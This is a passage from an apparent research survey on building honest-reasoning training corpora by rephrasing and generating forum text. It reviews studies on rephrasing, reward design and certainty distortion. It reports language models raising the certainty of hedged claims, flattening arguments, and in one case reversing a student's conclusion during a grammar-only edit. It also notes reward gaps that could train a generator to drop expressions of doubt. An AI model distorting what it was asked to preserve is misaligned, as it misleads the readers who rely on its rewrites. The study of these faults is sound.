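Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. The models learned no faster from rephrased text alone than from web text. With a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text, the longer runs reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone. The web text was unfiltered and left plenty of room for improvement, so the speed-up for well-written forum posts would probably be smaller.

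The studies disagree about the best fraction of rephrased text:

- Kang and colleagues settled on about 30%, judging by the loss on a range of English texts.
- Niklaus and colleagues did best with 60% to 80%, judging by test scores, but every fraction from 10% to 90% beat their baseline.
- Kim and colleagues did best when 75% to 90% of the training sequences came from the synthetic stream, judging by the loss on the original kind of web text.

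A shortage of real text probably explains much of the difference. Kang's team had plenty of fresh web text, so each rewrite replaced new text. Kim's team had only 204 million real tokens, so each rewrite replaced another pass over the same pages. The shortage may also explain why larger models tolerated less rephrased text in Kang's experiments but gained more from it in Kim's. Kang's team gave models of every size the same 50 billion tokens, while Kim's larger model had even less real text for its size than the smaller one.

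Forum text is scarce, which favours a high fraction. The table shows what that would mean for LessWrong in a 15-trillion-token run, assuming 20 passes over the originals and 32 rewrites shortened as much as Kim's.

| Rephrased fraction of the forum text | Rephrased tokens | All forum tokens | Share of the run | Passes over the rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 billion | 5.8 billion | 0.04% | 0.5 |
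| 50% | 4.1 billion | 8.2 billion | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 12.2 billion | 16.3 billion | 0.11% | 3.3 |

At 30%, about 15 rewrites of each document would be enough for a single pass. Even at 75%, the forum and its rewrites would make up only about a thousandth of the run. Raising that share much further would require either more passes than the experiments support or hundreds of rewrites per document, well beyond the number at which the gain from separate rewrites levelled off in Kim's experiment.

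### Training a generator to be faithful

Instead of relying on a prompt, a developer can train the generator to stay close to the source. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, did this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. They trained two small generators, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. For each web page, the generator wrote eight versions, and training favoured those that earned more than the average of the eight. The reward had four parts:

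reward = 3 × (quality of the rewrite − quality of the original) + meaning + structure + length

The quality score comes from DataMan, a model that rates text on 13 criteria, such as coherence and focus, and gives an overall mark of up to 5. Each of the other parts is 1 if the rewrite passes a check and 0 if it fails:

- **Meaning:** an automatic measure of similarity, BERTScore, must be at least 0.65.
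- **Structure:** another language model must judge that the rewrite has the same kind of layout as the original.
- **Length:** the rewrite may be at most 1.25 times as long as the original.

Yu and Xiong tested the generators by training models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, after keeping only the best of each. These are average scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using the better of the two generators:

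| Model size | Originals only | With WRAP rewrites | With RePro rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.217 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.299 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.354 | 0.340 | 0.367 |

RePro's relative gains range from 14.5% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest. WRAP's Wikipedia-style rewrites made the two larger models worse. Yu and Xiong suggest that WRAP lost too much of the variety and character of the original text, which matters more for larger models.

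Much of RePro's benefit came from faithfulness. Removing the three faithfulness rewards and rewarding only quality lowered the smallest model's score from 0.217 to 0.195. In a check of 30,000 rewrites, RePro kept 95% of the originals' key points and omitted up to 92% fewer than prompt-based methods did.

Most of the improvement came from rewriting poor web pages, however. Nearly two-thirds of the rewrites that passed the final quality filter came from pages that had originally failed it, and rewriting only such pages gave 77% of the total gain. A carefully written forum has fewer poor pages to improve. Better prose also wouldn't fix the bad arguments in its weak posts, and might make them more convincing.

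The rewards have gaps that matter for honest reasoning. Changing "may" to "does" hardly affects the similarity of two long passages, so the rewrite would probably pass the check on meaning. The length check wouldn't penalise deleting a caveat, because it penalises only text that grows too long. A one-point gain in quality adds as much reward as all three faithfulness rewards combined. If DataMan scores confident prose higher, training could push the generator to remove expressions of doubt.

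The 22 test tasks wouldn't reveal such a change. They cover common sense, language, reading, symbolic problems and general knowledge, and none checks whether a model's stated confidence is justified. The other rephrasing studies have the same limitation, since they mostly measure knowledge or average loss.

Yu and Xiong suggest that future rewards could use a checklist. For a forum, the checklist could cover whether the rewrite keeps who made each claim, how sure they were, what evidence they gave and which objections they accepted. A builder could also use the same checklist without reinforcement learning, to filter rewrites from an ordinary generator.

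## Generating new text in the manner of the corpus

Unlike a rephrased document, newly generated text has no original that a builder can check it against. The honest-reasoning corpus supplies examples, topics or rules, and the generator supplies the claims, the evidence and the stated confidence, so the new text can contain errors that appear in no source document. For example, a generator asked for a LessWrong-style post on sleep might write, "I'm about 75% confident, mainly because of a 2016 trial with 400 nurses." If there was no such trial, the sentence presents false evidence in a careful tone.

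Most of the tested methods lower this risk by keeping a source document in the prompt.

### Linking the ideas in a small source

EntiGraph is an early method for expanding a very small corpus. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used it to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and short books. The source text came to 1.3 million tokens. The method has two steps:

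1. A generator (GPT-4 Turbo) reads a document and lists its main people, places and concepts.
2. The generator receives the document again with two or three items from the list, and writes an analysis of how they are related.

The number of combinations grows quickly. A document with 20 items has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Yang and colleagues generated 455 million tokens, 350 times the amount of text they started with.

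They trained Llama 3 8B for two passes over the generated text, mixed with some general web text, and then asked it 4,609 four-choice questions about the articles without showing it the articles. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages while answering, so training on the generated text gave 80% of the improvement that looking up passages gave. Plain rephrasing improved accuracy much more slowly, and they stopped it at 38 million tokens of rephrased text. Training on the original articles alone made the model less accurate than it was before training.

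Yang and colleagues explain the gain as a rearrangement of knowledge. If one sentence links A to B and another links B to C, a model trained on both may still not learn that A is linked to C. The generator works out the missing link and writes it down. In their mathematical model of this process,

accuracy ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a(k))^t)

Here t is the number of generation steps, p is the fraction of pairs that the source links directly, and C is the further fraction that can be reached through chains of links. The sum covers groups of pairs, where μ(k) is the size of a group and a(k) is the chance of adding one of its links at each step. As t grows, the sum shrinks to zero, so accuracy levels off at p + C.

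In this model a link is either known or unknown, which is a problem for text meant to show honest reasoning. Suppose an author is 80% sure that A causes B and 70% sure that B causes C. If the two judgements are independent, the author should be only 56% sure that both links hold, but a generator prompted to explain how A relates to C could easily state the connection as fact.

At the same rate, the method would produce about 71 billion tokens from all of LessWrong. One pass over them would make up nearly 0.5% of a 15-trillion-token training run, compared with 0.03% for 20 passes over the forum itself. But the new text would analyze the posts' content, so it would probably teach a model more about LessWrong's opinions than about how its members weigh evidence.

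### Adding the reasoning between sentences

A generator can also leave the source text as it is and insert explanations. Que, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REER-PT*, choose the places for them by measuring perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The procedure is:

1. Measure the perplexity of each sentence, given the text before it.
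2. Starting with the hardest sentences, have a generator reject any that a reader couldn't infer from the earlier text, such as those that introduce an arbitrary name or date. Keep about one sentence per 1,000 tokens.
3. Have the generator write several notes, usually of 500 to 1,000 words, on why the chosen sentence follows. Discard notes that give away its wording or facts.
4. Rewrite each note part by part, keeping the version that most lowers the perplexity of the text that follows.
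5. Insert the best note before the sentence if it works better than no note.

The first drafts lowered the perplexity of the chosen passages from 24.8 to 21.9, and the rewriting lowered it to 20.5. The notes expanded a corpus of 23 billion tokens to 42 billion.

Que and colleagues then trained two models with 680 million parameters, one on the original corpus and one on the expanded version. They also trained both on the same 500 billion tokens of general text. The model trained with notes scored higher on all 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points. It also trained on 4% more tokens, which may explain part of the gain. It scored lower on all three coding tests, by 1.8 to 2.7 points, apparently because it had learned to mix explanations into its programs.

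On a forum, these notes would suffer from hindsight, like the rationales that Kim and colleagues inserted into web pages. A sentence such as "I now think I was wrong about this" is hard to predict, so the method might well select it and then improve the note until the change of mind looked foreseeable. A builder could reduce this by hiding the next sentence from the generator and using perplexity only to choose among the notes. The choice would still involve some hindsight, but each note would be an attempt to reason forwards.

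The method would also skip most comments. An average LessWrong comment has about 140 tokens, too few for even one note, so the builder would have to join whole threads first.

### Rewriting a passage and judging the result

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Meta in which a stronger model rewrites training text and judges what the model in training writes. The method divides each document into passages of 128 tokens. The candidates for each passage can include the original, a rewrite by the stronger model, and up to 16 attempts by the model in training. The stronger model scores the candidates, and training makes the best one more likely and the worst one less likely.

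The text before the passage stays unchanged even if it is unsafe or badly written, so the model learns to follow bad text with good text. This would be useful for honest reasoning, since a model could learn to answer an overconfident post carefully. It couldn't learn that from a corpus with all the overconfident posts removed.

Tan and colleagues used the rewriter only in their safety experiments, where a 1.4-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1. For factuality, they used only the judge. It gave each attempt 1 point if it found no false statements, half a point if it found possible ones and 0 if it found definite ones, then added a score for general quality. The average factuality score rose from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after ordinary training on the same source of text. The judge also marked most of the tests, so some of the gain may reflect its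 biases, but the model also improved on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge.

When the model trained on its own attempts without the judge, it learned to write strings of meaningless but safe words, and its output lost 98% of comparisons with the original model's.

The factuality judge wouldn't make a model better calibrated. Its instructions were to penalise statements that are clearly false or impossible and to ignore plausible ones, so it would probably accept "this will almost certainly happen" about any event that could happen. Tan and colleagues found that training for safety didn't improve factuality, nor did training for factuality improve safety, and concluded that developers must reward each quality they want. Calibration would presumably need its own reward.

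### Writing from a list of values

A generator can also work from written rules, such as those of Skeptics Stack Exchange. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this with a "constitution" of 35 articles in six domains. The six articles in the honesty domain cover factual accuracy, honesty about one's own confidence, deception, manipulation, people's freedom to form their own beliefs, and intellectual humility. The generator's guidelines include questions to ask about each passage, such as "Is the claimed confidence level appropriate given the evidence presented?"

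They started with 500 billion tokens of general training text. A classifier scored every document for safety, and they selected all those marked harmful plus an equal amount of ordinary text. This came to 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the total. For each one, the generator Qwen3.5-35B-A3B read the constitution and the document up to a random point, then wrote a short first-person reflection that cited any relevant articles. They inserted the reflection at that point, after a special marker. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training tokens. Generating them took about 13,000 GPU-hours.

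To choose a generator, Minder and colleagues used a judge model, Kimi K2.5, to compare four candidates on 5,000 documents. Six of the researchers had first reviewed sample reflections and used the reviews to adjust the judge until it agreed with them about 80% of the time on which reflections to accept. Typical faults included summarising the page without reacting to it and opening with a stock phrase. The judge scored relevance, specificity, tone and use of the constitution. It didn't check whether the page's claims were true, which can matter a great deal in deciding whether the page is overconfident.

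They trained one model on reflections throughout pretraining, a second only in midtraining and a third on none. All three then had the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations with answers written by the same generator under the same constitution. One test asks which of four actions fits the constitution, and another presents dilemmas in which an AI system can choose a risky action, such as deceiving someone. The table gives the advantage of the first model in percentage points:

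| Test | Compared with | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constitution questions | No reflections | 6 | 18 |
| Hard constitution questions | Midtraining only | 7 | 14 |
| Risky dilemmas | No reflections | 2 | 18 |
| Risky dilemmas | Midtraining only | 4 | 19 |

Early exposure helped more in the larger run. The midtraining model had seen the same reflections, so the result is evidence against leaving honest-reasoning text entirely to midtraining. In DatologyAI's experiments, however, a late start suited small sets of specialised text.

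The first-person voice mattered too. In the smaller model, third-person reflections and plain summaries left the score on constitution questions close to that of a model trained without reflections. This supports keeping the "I" in forum posts rather than turning them into encyclopedia articles. Post-training also had to match, since the advantage on risky dilemmas disappeared when the answers in the post-training conversations came from other sources.

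None of the tests measured calibration. A model may choose the honest action in a story and still give 90% confidence to claims that are true half the time. The two models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, but neither ranking matched the constitution significantly better than chance. SYNTH, a training corpus written entirely by language models, is more relevant to calibration because its reasoning includes confidence markers.

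For honest reasoning, a builder could attach the reflections to pages that make strong claims on weak evidence instead of to harmful pages. A reflection on a supplement advertisement might say, "The only trial cited here had 20 people, so I'd want a larger one before believing this." The weak evidence is already on the page, so the generator has little need to invent facts.

### How closely generated comments resemble real ones

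The most direct way to imitate a corpus is to show a generator real threads and ask for more like them. People often can't tell the results from human writing. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed participants a real Reddit conversation beside a generated one on the same topic. Participants mistook the generated conversation for the real one 39% of the time. They correctly identified conversations by Llama 3 70B only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, which implies that those by the other generator, GPT-4o, were easier to spot. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) also reports that readers find it hard to recognise generated comments on the 2016 US election.

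Generated text still differs measurably from the text it imitates. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), Google's Gemini wrote comments with less joy and more anger than the originals. This happened with both styles of prompt, so rewording the prompt may not be enough to correct a generator's tone. Gemini matched the formality of the original comments about 74% of the time.

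Further training on human posts seems to make generated text more human-like than prompting does. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) compares real replies on the social network X with generated ones. Fine-tuned models came closer to human writing than prompted models did, but automatic classifiers could still detect their replies. A forum builder could fine-tune a copy of the generator on the forum's posts before using it to write new threads.

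Passing as human is a poor test of honest reasoning, since people often write confident nonsense. The standard checks are broader but still don't test for honest reasoning. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares a simulated technology forum with a real one on activity, who replies to whom, toxicity, topics and style. *CARD* (2026), a study of simulated credit card discussions, describes a similar benchmark for Reddit threads. Anyone building such a corpus would also need to check whether the generated commenters express more doubt when their evidence is weaker.

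Concessions would be easier to count. On ChangeMyView, about one comment in 87 earns a delta for changing someone's view. If half of all generated threads ended with somebody changing their mind, a model would learn that people do so far more readily than they really do. Generated concessions should match the real rate and come in response to the better arguments.

### A prompt for a forecasting comment

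Forecasting is the kind of honest reasoning that is easiest to check, which makes it a good place to try imitation. A prompt might read:

> Write a comment of 150 to 250 words on the forecasting question below, for other forecasters to read. Use only the evidence supplied, all of which dates from before the forecast date. Start with how often similar events have happened, if the evidence shows this. Give the best reason to expect the opposite outcome. State a probability and name one piece of news that would change it. Don't invent statistics, sources or personal experiences. If the evidence is too thin to move you from the usual rate, say so.
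>
> Question and exact conditions for a "yes": …
>
> Forecast date: …
>
> Evidence: …

The generator will supply a probability whether or not it has any basis for one. Suppose it writes "70%" in comments on 1,000 different questions, and 400 of the events happen. Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The average score here is

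0.4 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.33

These forecasts score worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster with no information would get by answering "50%" every time. Training on the comments can't correct the error, because the comments don't record the outcomes. A model therefore can't learn how confident to be from invented probabilities.

### Tying the probability to an outcome

To make the numbers informative, a builder should use questions that closed after the generator's training data ended and whose outcomes the builder knows. Otherwise, the generator may produce a confident "forecast" from a memorized answer.

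The builder can learn little about a forecast from one outcome, since an event given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten, so the builder has to look at many forecasts together. If the generator gives a 90% chance on 1,000 questions and 720 of the events happen, its "90%" corresponds to a probability of about 72%. The builder can then regenerate the comments with 72% as the stated probability, so that the argument fits the corrected number.

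Keeping only the best-scoring comment on each question would be a mistake. Suppose the generator writes ten comments on one question, with probabilities from 30% to 95%. The builder would keep the 95% comment if the event happens and the 30% comment if it doesn't. The selected comments would have excellent scores, but only because the builder chose them after seeing the results. A model trained on them would learn to give extreme probabilities that the evidence doesn't justify.

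The supply of resolved questions limits how accurate the correction can be. The set of written forecasts from Good Judgment Open covers 441 questions. Dividing them into ten groups by stated probability would put about 44 in each, and the measured rate for forecasts near 70% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. More comments on the same questions wouldn't help, because they share the same outcomes. Ten times as many questions would reduce the error to about 2 points. On topics with no outcome to check, the prompt should ask for the reasons for doubt but not for a probability.

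## How rewriting changes stated confidence and argument

When a generator rephrases a forum post, it should keep each sentence as certain as the author made it, but generators often fail to do this. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this certainty distortion in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. In tests on single sentences, up to 75% of a generator's rewrites differed in certainty from the originals, and most generators raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

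A rewrite of this kind can get every fact right and still lose what an honest-reasoning corpus is meant to supply.

### Measuring a change in certainty

The obvious method is to score each text for certainty, from 0 to 1, and subtract:

change = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the original

Belem and colleagues scored sentences with existing classifiers and found that the scores bunched together near the top. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence whose findings "suggested" that the liver matters in a certain disease, and only 0.999 to a version whose findings "strongly support" the idea.

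They had more success with direct comparison. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, read the original and the rewrite without knowing which was which, and chose one of five answers about which text stated its main finding more confidently. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. If both answers favoured the same text, the weaker answer counted, and if they favoured different texts, the pair counted as a tie. The distortion rate is then

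distortion rate = (rewrites that sound surer + rewrites that sound less sure) / all rewrites

To check the judge, 129 people each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. They often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the annotators' average view, while a typical annotator's answers correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge therefore matches the general view better than one more person would, although this is easier to do when people agree so little.

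In a test with known answers, an earlier version of the judge correctly identified 99 of 100 sentences that Belem and colleagues had made less certain and 91 of 100 that they had made more certain. But it also flagged a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, so some of the measured distortion is probably noise.

### Five generators and two kinds of text

The main experiment used 397 single-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. Five generators paraphrased the findings and also rewrote them as a newspaper journalist would. They paraphrased the X-ray sentences and also simplified them for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed:

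| Generator | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The first column is closest to what a forum builder would do. In one example, the original text was that parents' happiness at a birth "may be" strongest the first time, and Gemini's paraphrase changed "may be" to "is".

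Imitating journalists doesn't fully explain the high rates for news. When the same judge compared the findings with real news reports about them, it marked a change in 23.9% of cases. This comparison is rough, because the journalists may have had other information and weren't trying to preserve the original sentence.

On the scientific findings, Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, all the models except Llama raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

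Rewriting distorted cautious sentences the most. Belem and colleagues ranked the findings by certainty and compared the least certain quarter with the most certain quarter. All the generators except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most cautious findings, but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. A builder amplifies a forum largely for its cautious sentences, so the average distortion of the forum's text could be worse than these overall rates suggest.

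Most of the changes were small. Counting only the judge's "clearly" answers lowers the range for news rewriting from 44–75% to 4–16%. Four of the five generators made more clear increases in confidence than clear decreases. A reader might not notice the smaller changes, but a model trained on millions of such sentences could still learn the overall drift.

Shortening explains part of the drift, because a generator can save words by cutting hedges without losing the main point. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer. But several generators raised the certainty of about half the news rewrites that stayed within one word of the original length. The encyclopedia-style rewrites in Kim and colleagues' experiment were much shorter than their sources, so that method could remove many hedges from forum posts.

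### Larger generators, less randomness and repeated rewriting

Using a larger generator doesn't reliably help. On news rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, but the full-sized GPT-5.4 did no better than its nano version. On X-ray paraphrases, Opus changed 27.4% and Haiku 29.1%. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate of any generator on that task, 11.1%. It was also the judge and might have favoured its own writing, but an older classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order.

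Reducing randomness didn't help either. Generators normally choose each token partly at random, with the amount of randomness controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, they always choose the most likely token. This increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater confidence, perhaps because the most likely wording is often the more confident one.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that temperature had the opposite effect on a related fault. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts and looked for conclusions that had become too broad, such as a result about the patients in one trial restated as a claim about patients in general. The odds of such a conclusion were 76% lower at temperature zero than at 0.7. The two studies used different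 models, tasks and measures, so a builder should test temperature settings on the generator and text they plan to use.

Rewriting can also make claims in forum text too broad. For example, it might turn "Most of the nurses I spoke to disliked the new rota" into "Nurses dislike the new rota". The original contains no "may" or "probably", so a check that only counts hedges would miss the change.

Repeated rewriting can distort stated confidence more than a single rewrite does. Belem and colleagues had each generator paraphrase its own output for five rounds and compared every version with the original. On scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. On X-ray sentences, the share that sounded surer than the original kept rising, from 20% to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the share that sounded less sure stayed nearly flat. In one chain, the wording about fluid in the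 chest changed from "could be" to "may be present" in the next version, and then to a plain statement that the fluid was there.

The X-ray reports used hedging words about three times as often as the findings (4.84 per 100 words, compared with 1.54), so the generators had more hedging to remove. Text from a heavily hedged forum might lose hedging in the same way.

Factual errors build up as well. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), models translated English documents into another language and back for 100 rounds. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs had fallen onto the road. By the tenth round through Thai, a bus was fined instead. Translation through French preserved facts much better. A builder who wants 32 versions of a post should therefore make each one directly from the author's own text.

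### From single sentences to whole posts

A fairly low rate per claim still affects most posts. With a plain paraphrasing prompt, the five generators raised the certainty of 26.7% of scientific findings on average. For a post with ten claims, if each has the same chance of inflation and the claims are independent,

chance that no claim sounds surer = (1 − 0.267)^10 ≈ 0.045

Only about 4.5% of such posts would contain no inflated claims, and the average post would contain 2.7. This assumes that each claim is inflated independently of the others, which is a strong assumption. If a generator tends to either keep or lose an author's cautious tone throughout a post, inflated claims will cluster in fewer posts. In the extreme case, 73% of posts would contain no inflated claims, but the average would still be 2.7 per post.

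Belem and colleagues found lower rates when they tested whole documents. When the generators paraphrased or summarised 500 research abstracts, 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims changed in certainty. The bias was stronger, with 3 to 11 times as many increases as decreases. Depending on the generator, 11.3% to 22.7% of claims sounded surer. By the same formula, 30% to 8% of ten-claim posts would then have no claim that sounded surer. In 800 X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty.

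Belem and colleagues call the document results initial evidence because they haven't validated this version of the judge against independent human judgements. The judge also compares only claims that appear in both texts, so if a generator drops a sentence where the author admits they didn't check something, the omission may not count as distortion.

### Asking the generator to preserve certainty

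The cheapest remedy is to ask. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the prompt, one after another. The first was to preserve the meaning, the second not to hallucinate, and the third to "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." The table gives averages for the five generators on scientific findings:

| Rewrites of scientific findings | Plain prompt | All three instructions |
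|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases that sound surer | 26.7% | 19.4% |
| Paraphrases that sound less sure | 23.9% | 20.7% |
| Paraphrases with any change | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| News rewrites with any change | 64.3% | 41.9% |

The first two instructions only slightly lowered the share of paraphrases that sounded more confident than the original, from 26.7% to 24.6%. Adding the third lowered it to 19.4%. With all three, increases and decreases in confidence were about equally common.

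If a generator's overstatements and understatements of confidence balance out, the average confidence of the corpus stays about right, but the errors in individual sentences remain. Suppose an author writes "probably" when the evidence is good and "might" when it is thin. If the generator replaces "probably" with "might" as often as it does the reverse, the corpus expresses as much doubt as before, but the wording matches the evidence less closely. A model trained on it would have more trouble learning when to hedge.

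The effect on training depends on how much of the forum text is rephrased. If rephrasing alters the stated certainty of 40.1% of claims, about 12% of all claims would be altered in a mixture with 30% rephrased text, and about 30% in a mixture with 75% rephrased text.

The experiment may have made hedges harder to preserve than necessary, because its prompt for scientific paraphrases pushed the generator to replace them by telling it to avoid copying phrases from the source. A builder could instead ask the generator to copy each statement of confidence word for word and rephrase only the surrounding text, but Belem and colleagues didn't test this.

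Even a longer prompt can fail to protect stated confidence. One prompt in *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of bias in automated peer review, forbids any change to claims, results, numbers or citations. Another calls for fewer hedges while preserving all claims and evidence, which means that confidence counts as style in these prompts. A builder who borrows the first prompt therefore needs to add a rule that preserves the original level of certainty.

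*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt for setting a sentence's confidence to a specified level. The generator removes any existing hedges, then adds new ones from a list. Someone using this method on forum posts would first have to record how sure each author was of each claim. A short list of hedges would also make every author sound the same.

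Any rephrasing prompt needs testing before use, because reasonable instructions can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of an overbroad conclusion roughly doubled.

### Changes to the author's position

A rewrite can also weaken or reverse the argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who could use a chatbot, 27 relied on it heavily. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among these 27 than among the 45 people who wrote without a chatbot.

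The result comes from one essay question, and a language model classified the essays. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. Heavy users let the chatbot write much of the text, so the finding is better evidence about imitation than about rephrasing.

A second experiment is closer to rephrasing. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with instructions ranging from general improvement to correcting only the grammar. They then compared the essays' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The students' own revisions had shifted the embeddings slightly, in various directions. The models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to fix only the grammar or make minimal edits.

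One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. While editing the essay's grammar, Claude deleted "perhaps" and switched the benefits and drawbacks, so the reason now supported the opposite conclusion.

The models also saw an expert's comments on each draft and may have made some of the changes in response. Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so the distances alone don't show how many arguments changed. The example still shows that a grammar edit can damage an argument, and a builder who cleans up forum posts with a language model before training would run the same risk.

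A rewrite can be both more certain and more neutral than the original. Suppose an author writes, "I'm about 70% sure this policy is a mistake", and the generator produces, "The policy has clear benefits and serious drawbacks." The new sentence is confident, but it omits the author's judgement that the policy is probably a mistake. A corpus builder therefore has to compare both the overall conclusion and the separate claims of a rewritten post with the original.

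Rewriting also tends to remove the first person, as encyclopedia-style prompts do. Even minimal edits cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas the students' own revisions barely changed it. In the essays about money, heavy chatbot users relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience, than people writing alone.

### Loss of variety in style

Rewriting makes different authors sound more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 research abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. In most cases the texts became more uniform in complexity. The statistically significant reductions in variance ranged from 21% to 50%, and the largest came from Llama's rewrites of the stories. On other texts, rewriting reduced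 the accuracy of programs that predict an author's age, politics or personality by about six percentage points on average.

The rewrites seem to have preserved content much better than style. Sourati and colleagues scored how close each rewrite was in meaning to its original, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. For a developer who wants a model to learn facts, some loss of style may be acceptable.

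For honest-reasoning text, a high similarity score is weak evidence that a rewrite preserved the stated confidence. Belem and colleagues found that similarity stayed high even though certainty often changed in the same experiments, and RePro's faithfulness rewards use a similar measure. Varied wording also has some value in itself. Forum authors express moderate confidence in many ways, from "I'd bet on it, but not much" to "60%, mostly because of the second study", and a generator that turns them all into "it is likely that" erases those differences.

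The Reddit texts in this study were creative stories, and none of these studies measured how rewriting changes stated confidence in forum posts. Rewriting could preserve confidence better in posts than in research findings if generators copy plain statements such as "I'm 70% sure", or worse if they omit them.

### Checking the rewrites

These results suggest a procedure for checking a rephrased forum. The evidence for its steps is uneven:

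1. **Start every version from the author's text.** The experiments with repeated rewriting support this, although they used research findings, X-ray reports and translated documents.
2. **Fix the details that mustn't change.** These include numbers, quotations, explicit probabilities and who said what. A simple program can confirm that each number and quotation is still there. Attributions need a closer check, because a name can survive beside the wrong claim. The prompt in *Style over Substance?* has rules of this kind, but none of these studies measured how well such rules work on a forum.
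3. **Tell the generator to preserve certainty.** Belem and colleagues tested this instruction, and it helped only partly.
4. **Compare the claims in pairs.** A judge should see each original claim beside its new version, in both orders, without knowing which is which. Belem and colleagues validated this for single sentences. Separate checks should cover missing claims, how widely each claim applies and the conclusion of the post.
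5. **Reject and regenerate claims that fail.** Belem and colleagues propose rejecting bad rewrites or choosing the best of several, but they didn't test either.
6. **Have people read a sample.** It should include plenty of posts in which authors hedge or admit mistakes.

Regenerating single claims takes much less computation than regenerating whole posts. If 40.1% of claims change even with the best prompt, and the claims are independent, a rewrite of a ten-claim post has about a 0.6% chance of preserving them all, so the builder would need about 170 attempts on average. Rewriting each claim until it passes would take about 1.7 attempts per claim, or 17 claim rewrites for the whole post. Some claims will keep failing because the same generator tends to repeat its mistakes, and for these the builder can restore the author's original sentence.

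The judge's errors are another reason to work claim by claim. If it wrongly flags a difference in 13% of faithfully rewritten claims, as in the test with known answers, a perfect rewrite of a ten-claim post would pass only about 25% of the time. A builder could reject only the clear changes, and separately check that the slight ones don't tend to increase confidence across the corpus.

Discarding failed rewrites would introduce a new bias toward confident claims, because generators distort cautious claims more often and so more of their rewrites would fail. Suppose that half of a forum's claims are cautious, and that 40% of their rewrites pass, compared with 60% for confident claims. Only 40% of the surviving rewrites would then be cautious. Each might be faithful to its author, but together they would overstate the forum's confidence. Restoring the author's sentence whenever a rewrite fails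 avoids this, but leaves the most cautious claims with less new wording.

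## Faults of the community and of the generator that amplification strengthens

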